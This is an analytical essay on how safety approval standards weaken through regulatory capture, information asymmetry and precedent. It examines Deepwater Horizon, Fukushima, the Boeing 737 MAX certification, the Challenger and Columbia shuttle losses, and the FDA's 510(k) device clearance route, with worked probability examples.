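Such stories make cultural capture plausible, but they don't show that it changed a decision. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several causes and that good data are hard to find. The looser financial rules of the 1990s and 2000s were also defended with respectable arguments, such as that they made credit cheaper. Carpenter and Moss would call a shared outlook capture only if companies had deliberately cultivated it and the public had suffered. Intent matters less for the approval standard, because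 an official who thinks like the applicant will tend to underestimate the chance of harm and worry more about delay, even if nobody planned it.

### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. BP's Macondo well beneath it then released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, had approved the well. The agency leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling.

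The main official inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Deep Water* (2011), blamed the government as well as the industry. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission found that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation in 1982 and lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the commission, said that regulators were "consistently outmatched" and that revenue had come before safety.

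Three parts of the approval standard had weakened or failed to keep up as companies moved into deeper water: the evidence required, the checking and the written criterion. MMS accepted BP's exploration plan and drilling application without a thorough environmental review. The number of inspectors had not kept pace with the number and complexity of deep wells. Four days before the explosion, BP asked to set a cement plug much deeper than the rules normally allowed, and MMS agreed the same day. No rule required the pressure test that the rig's crew misread on the day of the explosion.

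The popular explanation for the regulatory failure before the 2010 Gulf oil spill was that industry had captured the Minerals Management Service (MMS). A 2008 scandal seemed to confirm this, although the employees involved collected revenue. The Interior Department's inspector general reported that nine MMS employees had taken gifts from industry and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. In *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan points out that such misconduct occurred largely in a unit separate from the regulatory offices in both location and function.

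Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, argues that MMS was following the wishes of Congress, presidents and the public, all of whom wanted more drilling. Among the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified, he found 22 that dealt substantially with offshore regulation from 1982 to 1995 but only one from 1996 to 2009, and that one was mostly about drilling on land. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deep-water leases, although companies did not yet have the technology to drill there safely. Respondents to a Gallup poll favoured environmental protection over economic growth by almost four to one in 1990, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

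Hearings show what Congress paid attention to but not who shaped its priorities, and the oil industry had also supported more drilling. The best evidence of capture is the industry's deliberate effort to keep out one requirement. The American Petroleum Institute helped write the industry's safety standards while acting as its main lobbyist. According to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*, the commission found that the institute had fought for years against rules that would have required companies to run a formal system for managing safety. Other countries already had such rules, and the United States adopted one only after the blowout. A lack of staff and skill under politicians who wanted oil explains the hurried permits and thin inspections better than capture does.

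Congress openly chose more drilling without openly accepting more danger. In 14 years of discussing the benefits, it held almost no hearings on whether the regulator could control the risk. Much of the lost protection therefore counts as erosion even where capture doesn't explain it.

A month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary ordered MMS split into separate bodies, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. Carrigan found that the split did little to change how the staff worked together. It also did not by itself supply the expertise that the commission had found missing.

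### Japan's nuclear regulator

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings and concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. The commission found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

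The commission relied largely on evidence of what the regulators had known and how they had dealt with the companies. Since 2006, both NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave the company no specific instructions. Another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told plant operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for leaving this out. The Diet's commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence.

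Japan issued stricter earthquake guidelines in 2006 and required operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO decided to put off its final report from 2009 to 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed strengthening but left the company to do the work on its own initiative.

Enforcement after approval failed most clearly. The government had licensed the reactors decades earlier, and NISA did not make TEPCO act on what both had since learned. The written criterion was also weak because it left out a long loss of power. Protection could fall short without either becoming laxer, because knowledge of the danger grew while the requirements stayed much the same. Nobody openly decided to accept the higher risk.

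Capture explains more at NISA than at MMS. The commission concluded that TEPCO had used its close relationship with the regulators to weaken regulation, the kind of deliberate action Carpenter and Moss look for. A shortage of staff can't explain why NISA didn't act on a danger it knew about.

But the commission also found that NISA's lack of expertise had led to its capture, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A regulator that can't assess a danger itself has to rely on the company's account of it. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. A separate government inquiry found that the company didn't give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. A regulator with its own experts could have made the calculation years earlier.

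## What happens when the applicant knows more than the regulator?

For more than two years, TEPCO had a tsunami estimate that its regulator had not seen. Economists use the term information asymmetry for cases like this, where the applicant knows more about its product and tests than the regulator does. Some gap is unavoidable because the company designed the product. The gap lowers the approval standard in practice when the company chooses what to disclose, when it sends more material than officials can absorb, or when its own staff take over the checking because nobody else has the skill. The written criterion stays the same, and officials may sincerely believe they are applying it.

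### Choosing which tests to show

Suppose a product that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. The company could run 14 independent tests and report only a pass, without saying anything false. The chance that the product fails all 14 is 0.95^14, or about 49%, so the company has about a 51% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

The regulator will also misjudge the products it approves. Suppose that companies develop good and bad products in equal numbers and that a good product passes a test 90% of the time. If each company runs one test, about 1 in 19 of the products that pass will be bad. If each company runs 14 tests and shows only its best result, the figure is about 1 in 3. A regulator that doesn't know about the hidden tests will still assume 1 in 19. If only bad products cause harm, the true value of p, the chance of harm in the decision rule, is more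 than six times the regulator's estimate.

Requiring two passes helps less than it seems to. A bad product would pass two tests out of two only 1 time in 400, but if the company runs 14 tests, the product has a 15% chance of passing at least two. Seeing the failures helps much more. A good product would pass about 13 of the 14 tests and a bad one about 1, so a regulator with the full list would hardly ever confuse them. This is one reason American drug law requires applicants to file full reports of their investigations.

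The example assumes that each test's result depends on chance, independently of the others. Many engineering flaws appear every time someone tests for them, so repeating the test won't hide them. A company can still avoid the conditions that expose the flaw, or withhold a single alarming result.

### Too much to read

A company can also disclose everything without leaving the regulator better informed. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how the parties to a regulatory decision can gain control over it by supplying too much information. She blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter what is submitted, so participants find it safer to provide too much than too little. In a 2011 version of the article, Wagner points out that some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to make government decisions visible to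 the public. The resulting mass of technical detail hides those decisions from all but the best-informed insiders.

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 1,000 pages and doesn't know where the danger lies. She can read all of a 1,000-page application. If the application has 10,000 pages, she has a 10% chance of reading any particular page. If she has to connect facts on two separate pages to see the danger, her chance of reading both is about 1%.

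Wagner writes mainly about how general rules are made. Approval of a single product differs in that the applicant usually wants a quick answer, which gives it some reason to keep its file readable. That reason is weaker when the regulator has a fixed deadline. Complicated products also have long files even when the applicant doesn't intend to confuse the reviewer, who then faces the same problem.

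### Handing over the checks

A regulator can let the company's engineers do the checking instead of reading the material itself. The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month inquiry into the airliner after two crashes killed 346 people. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so its judgements of blame call for some caution. But the staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and many of the most damaging passages come from Boeing's emails.

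The FAA has delegated some of its checks for more than 50 years, because the people who best understand an aircraft system usually work for its manufacturer. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005, the FAA created a program that let Boeing appoint and manage these representatives. By the time of the MAX, about 1,500 representatives acted for the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them. They now had to raise most concerns through Boeing managers and advisers, which spared the FAA many enquiries but also cut it off from people who knew about problems.

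The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, so each engineer had to oversee more than 60 company representatives. The agency meant to delegate the low-risk, well-understood parts of a design and examine new or critical features itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 tasks in the 737 MAX's certification, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. An expert panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that the agency had at first kept responsibility for safety documents on the software that caused them, then delegated it.

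In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

A high rate of delegation doesn't prove that an aircraft is unsafe. Four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House committee examined only Boeing's program, so its findings don't show whether delegation works better elsewhere. Its evidence best supports the narrower conclusions that the FAA delegated tasks it should have kept and that Boeing's representatives did not pass on bad news.

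### How Boeing got the 737 MAX approved

In 2011, facing competition from a new Airbus, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres with the nose already high, this tended to push the nose up further, which could cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

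In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The test was a good reason to test more pilots, though one slow response doesn't show how often pilots would fail. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

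Boeing employees met in 2013 to discuss how to describe MCAS. They noted in the minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A representative acting for the FAA approved the plan.

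Boeing had a large financial interest in avoiding extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 planes, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing's program managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also failed to update the relevant certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw it, and it did not reanalyse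 what would happen if the more powerful system failed.

FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, having taken part in flight tests it affected, but they didn't tell the agency's other offices. The gap in knowledge was therefore partly between offices within the FAA.

The knowledge gap also existed within Boeing. In 2015, a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative asked what would happen if the system activated repeatedly. Colleagues explained away both concerns, and neither reached the FAA. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

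The FAA approved the design on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and others had done so.

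Boeing's superior knowledge lowered the bar here mainly through non-disclosure and delegation. The evidence for information capture is thinner. The expert panel found that Boeing gave fragmented information about MCAS to disconnected groups within the FAA. A draft FAA review after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. Reviewers would have had to connect scattered facts, but nobody has shown that Boeing scattered them on purpose. With hindsight, the panel believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special study of how MCAS used the stabilizer, and that this study would probably have exposed the danger.

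### When managers overruled the specialists

FAA managers sometimes overruled specialists who understood the danger, so better information wouldn't have settled every dispute. One dispute concerned the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments could cut if an engine broke apart in flight. Federal rules require designers to minimise such hazards. In 1997 the FAA had warned Boeing that it would revisit the issue if the 737 got new engines. But in 2016 the agency offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design.

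At least six specialists refused to endorse the offer. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that it did not meet the minimum level of safety, and a review board agreed. At least 18 FAA officials opposed it, including 13 technical experts. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed all rules, orders and procedures, and the design did not change. The cable did not contribute to either crash.

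A similar dispute arose over another Boeing airliner, the 787 Dreamliner. Boeing removed copper foil that protected the fuel in the wings from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before getting FAA approval. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. An FAA official told the committee's staff that he thought Boeing was gaming the system, since by then it could argue that scrapping the wings would cost millions of dollars. Boeing delivered no planes with these wings until the FAA had approved the change.

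The House committee describes the FAA's failures as regulatory capture. Boeing's appeal was deliberate, which meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is harder to show that the decisions went against the public interest, because managers may have good reasons to overrule specialists, and the committee accepts their right to do so. In the case of the rudder cable, the committee complained that nobody had given 18 colleagues a persuasive answer.

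The outcome was clearer for the 787's lithium batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that during certification a colleague had proposed enclosing them in steel. He said managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who judged it unnecessary. In January 2013, batteries on two planes gave off fire and smoke. The FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container that vented outside the aircraft. Ali Bahrami, who had been in charge of the certification at the FAA, said the agency had done its best with the knowledge available at the time.

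### What Boeing and the FAA replied

Boeing denied that it had hidden MCAS. In a letter to the House committee on 3 September 2020, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the software, using its name and describing it as a "new" system. The committee agrees that Boeing did not conceal the existence of MCAS from regulators and that the software was technically part of Speed Trim. But Boeing's letter left out the 2013 plan to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim when speaking to outsiders. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of the old system, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely.

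Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended removing MCAS from the manual by saying that the company wanted to give pilots only useful information. The 2013 minutes recorded a different reason, the cost of certification and training. By October 2019, another Boeing executive had told the committee that pilots wanted more information and that the company would add it to the manuals.

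The FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, acknowledged in May 2019 that the agency and Boeing should have designated MCAS as safety-critical. But both the FAA and Boeing suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, the approval standard itself allowed Boeing to withhold a test result that cast doubt on one of its main safety assumptions.

### The 2020 reform

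Congress tried to close this gap in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that move the flight controls without a command from the crew can fail. It also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who will act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. For a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about human reactions before it delegates the decision on whether the feature complies. These provisions quite directly address the problem with the 10-second test. But a duty to disclose still depends on someone at the company recognising that a fact matters and someone at the agency understanding it.

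Congress soon loosened another part of the law. Boeing had argued that installing a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize warnings, was impractical and expensive on the MAX, and the FAA had excused the plane from having one. The 2020 law barred the FAA from approving airliners without such a system after December 2022. As the deadline arrived, Congress removed it for the two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, in exchange for other safety improvements. Congress acted openly, but it made approval easier shortly before the FAA was to decide on those two versions.

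### Giving the certificates back

The FAA also took back one of the tasks it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality. An airworthiness certificate confirms, at the end of production, that an individual plane is safe to operate. It is separate from the type certificate, which approves a design and covers every plane built to it.

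MCAS was a design flaw, so even a perfectly built MAX would have had it, and checking each plane before delivery could not have caught it. Those checks are meant to find planes that don't match the approved design. Boeing had delivered about 200 planes that didn't match by the time of the first crash. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on these planes. Boeing had known this since August 2017, and one of its representatives had agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

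From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 planes in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly. It returned the task to Boeing for all new planes of both types from 20 July 2026. According to the FAA (2026), eight months of data had shown that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates.

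This relaxation looks more like learning than erosion. The FAA collected new evidence before it acted, gave its reasons in public, and can take the authority back, as it did in 2019 and 2022. There was also a sensible argument for moving inspectors to an earlier stage. The FAA was issuing the certificates itself in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because bolts were missing.

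The evidence is still weaker than it sounds. The FAA's announcement didn't give the number of planes or defects. Boeing also knew that the agency was comparing results, and might have taken more care than it will later. The comparison could also miss rare defects. Suppose the FAA checked 250 planes in its own weeks, and one plane in 500 had a dangerous defect that Boeing's staff would miss. There would be a 61% chance that none of the planes the FAA checked had the defect, in which case the two sets of findings would look alike.

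The comparison also covers only the final check on each aircraft, so it can't show whether Boeing's representatives would now tell the FAA about a dangerous feature in a new design. They work under Boeing's wider delegation program, which the agency renewed for three years from June 2025, before the alternating weeks began.

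## How do past successes and past approvals lower the bar for the next case?

Even a regulator that knows everything the applicant knows can lower its safety standard if it judges each new case against the last one it approved. NASA kept accepting a flaw in the space shuttle because earlier flights with the same flaw had landed safely. The FDA clears thousands of medical devices a year because they resemble older ones, and each newly cleared device can then serve as the comparison for later ones.

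### The shuttle's O-rings

NASA approved each shuttle launch itself, without a license from any outside body. In its Flight Readiness Review, contractors certified their parts in writing and successive levels of management examined the evidence. On 28 January 1986, after 24 launches without a disaster, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight and its crew of seven died.

Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. By the original standard, any burn on a ring meant the joint wasn't working as designed.

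Thiokol had calculated that pressure inside the shuttle's booster would tighten the joint, but a test in 1977, before the shuttle had flown, showed that pressure opened it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". NASA later fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review for the next flight. A year later, Marshall's managers accepted test results showing that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, but the agency waived that requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two officials indicated to the Commission's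 staff that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

The tenth shuttle flight, in February 1984, returned with burned O-rings in both boosters. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The working standard had changed from no erosion to erosion below a calculated maximum, with a margin of about 5%.

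One of NASA's safety checks made damage to the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters more common. Before launch, technicians forced air into each joint to test for leaks, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. NASA later raised the air pressure to make the test more reliable. At the old pressures, only one of the first nine flights had damage in the field joints, which connected the booster's segments. At the new pressure, over half of flights did. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew about the connection, and knowing the cause probably made the damage easier to accept.

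In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past a primary ring, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have one too, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". The briefing ran to 18 pages at a middle level of review, but was cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature by the time it reached the top level.

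That April, a primary ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Only the secondary ring prevented a leak. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the leak test had missed a bad ring because the test pressure was too low, and that raising the pressure had solved the problem.

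In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. The Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, why. He replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said the entry was an error.

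### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. In a teleconference the evening before, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk in private, and one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers kept objecting, but the managers reversed the recommendation. The joint's temperature at launch was about 31°F.

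Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the Rogers Commission that the company had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol was instead trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. The burden of proof had moved from the people who wanted to launch to the people who objected, so Thiokol's lack of data on very cold launches became a reason to fly.

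Even the engineers' limit of 53°F came from precedent. It was the temperature of the January 1985 flight, and it became the limit because that flight had landed safely. But the flight had also returned with some of the worst damage so far, which was a reason to set the limit higher.

The participants had data that would have helped. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Commission included the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300.

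### What 24 safe flights could show

NASA's managers thought the shuttle was far safer than the engineers did. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

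Twenty-four safe flights could not settle this disagreement. If each flight has the same independent chance of failure f, the chance that all 24 succeed is (1 − f)^24. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the flights leave open at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

The record was therefore compatible with losing one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' estimate was right and an almost 100% chance if the managers' was, so the run was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. To support a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, close to the engineers' figure.

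The flights also provided evidence of danger in the joints. NASA officials argued that the rings had a "safety factor of three", because gas had burned only a third of the depth needed to make a ring fail. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam shouldn't have cracked at all. Under the earlier decision rule, each burned ring should have raised p, the estimated chance of disaster, but NASA treated each safe landing as a reason to lower it.

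Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had originally followed an FAA practice of certifying an engine for half the time that two test engines had run without failure, and the FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at that full time. Defenders of the limit said that only a complete break now counted as a failure, and no blade had broken. Feynman conceded that inspections between flights might make the limit safe, but nobody had shown that a crack always grows too slowly to break a blade during a flight.

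### Did anyone break the rules?

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how she began studying Challenger as an example of misconduct but changed her mind. Over more than a year, she checked three of the most controversial decisions and found that NASA's managers had followed the agency's rules each time. She also found that the waivers, which the Commission had treated as a way to ignore a launch constraint, were formal documents that officials signed after an extra review. The words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared on the engineering charts for other parts of the shuttle.

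Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety rule because nothing bad has followed. Engineers would find damage after a flight and report it as a possible danger. After analysing it, they would decide that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle would fly again. Each time, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted before, so the first acceptance became a precedent for the next. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had written the earlier analyses that accepted the damage.

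She also explains why the danger was hard to notice at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by several without any, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some of the worst damage seemed to have an unusual cause that was unlikely to recur. And once damage became frequent, people came to see it as routine.

Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck. But sincere analysis can still be poor. Feynman showed that the formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, some of it twice as high as the curve and some half as high. That was good reason to distrust the results, though Vaughan also had good reason to doubt that managers were knowingly gambling. Her finding is more troubling for a regulator, because stricter enforcement can't stop a bad decision that follows the rules.

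### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Vaughan reports that the investigating board learned that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. During Columbia's flight, managers classified the strike as a repair issue to handle after landing.

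The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found few differences between the organizational causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that NASA had reformed itself after Challenger, keeping better records of anomalies and creating a new safety office at headquarters. But the office never got the direct authority over all safety staff that the Challenger commission had recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they checked. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, and the board used her book on Challenger in its comparison, so its conclusion isn't independent support for her theory. The foam strikes are better evidence, because NASA had again become used to damage that the shuttle wasn't designed to withstand.

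### Drift toward an accident

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a general model of such cases in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organization's work as moving within three boundaries: costs it can't afford, a workload its staff can't bear, and conditions in which an accident happens. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures push the work toward the accident boundary. People feel costs and effort every day, but they rarely know how close an accident is. Extra layers of protection make this harder to judge, because one layer can fail without any visible effect.

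In April 1985, a primary O-ring in a space shuttle booster joint failed completely, but the secondary ring held and prevented an accident. A NASA manager told Vaughan that he used to spend far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA had to buy another, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

Rasmussen's model explains why an organization under pressure is likely to drift, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how close the organization is to an accident. Investigators can locate the boundary of safe operation with confidence only after someone has crossed it.

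The main objection to accounts of normalization is that they are written with hindsight. The shuttle had about 60,000 parts, and NASA gave more than 700 of them the same official danger rating as the booster joints. Investigators knew which part had failed, so they read its history as a series of ignored warnings. Vaughan accuses the Commission of this bias. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the only ones the Commission called to testify were the seven who opposed the launch.

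The objection also applies to Vaughan's account, because she too chose to study the part that failed. A fair test would examine every anomaly that NASA accepted and count how many led to harm. Suppose NASA accepted 100 anomalies and two caused accidents. An official who grounded the shuttle over each one would have been wrong 98 times, and her colleagues might have stopped listening to her.

But some of the warnings about the O-rings before the accident were unusually specific. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, the result could be "loss of human life". Hindsight makes it harder to say which accepted flaw will cause a disaster, but people could already see at the time that 24 safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they were taken to be.

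### Approval by resemblance

NASA kept approving the same design, but a regulator can also lower its standard across a series of different products if each one only has to match an earlier one. Congress made this kind of comparison part of American law in 1976, when it extended the FDA's powers over medical devices. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. Most other devices that require FDA review take a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.

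To be equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate and either the same technology or a different one that is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. Makers can usually show this with laboratory tests, without a trial in patients. The FDA then "clears" the device, and another company can use it as a predicate. The oldest predicates went on sale before the 1976 law, so a chain of comparisons may lead back to a device whose safety nobody had to prove to the FDA. Critics use the term "predicate creep" for the way small differences add up along such a chain.

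DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold an artificial hip called the ASR XL, in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial, based on its claimed equivalence to earlier devices. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces those claims through 95 devices over more than five decades. Surgeons had already abandoned some of the early metal-on-metal designs because too many failed. The ASR XL's metal surfaces shed particles that could damage nearby tissue, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after data from England and Wales showed that about one in eight needed replacing within five years.

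The law lets a company use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has forced that device off the market, and most recalls are voluntary. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 510(k) devices that had undergone the most serious class of recall, for problems that could cause grave injury or death. Among those with identifiable predicates, 44% had a predicate with a recall of the same class, about six times the rate for similar devices without such a recall. The comparison doesn't prove that companies copied the faults of earlier devices, because some kinds of device, such as ventilators, may be more likely to fail dangerously. But a recalled predicate is a good reason for a reviewer to ask whether the new device has fixed the problem.

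### The case for 510(k)

Manufacturers change their devices constantly, and most changes are small. If a company makes a proven surgical screw slightly longer, doctors would learn almost nothing from a new clinical trial, and it would delay a useful product. Comparing a new device with an older one also lets later companies benefit from what doctors have learned about the older device, and it keeps entry cheap enough for small firms to compete. Serious recalls are rare among the thousands of devices that the FDA clears each year, so clearing devices by comparison may prevent many false rejections while causing relatively few false approvals.

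In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine concluded that showing a device is equivalent to an earlier one cannot establish its safety if nobody properly assessed the earlier one. It accepted that many devices cleared this way were probably safe, but recommended replacing the route. The FDA kept it but tightened it in places, for example by starting to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements in 2016.

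The argument for the route is strongest when the predicate has been in use for a long time and the new device differs from it only slightly. The argument is weaker for a device like the ASR XL, which can fail years after surgery, because other companies may use it as a predicate before anyone knows how it performs.

### How small steps add up

Suppose reviewers treat a device as equivalent if it carries no more than 10% more risk than its predicate. If ten devices in a row each use the full allowance, the last carries 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original risk. If the first device seriously harmed 1% of patients, the last would harm about 2.6%, though no reviewer had accepted an increase of more than 10%.

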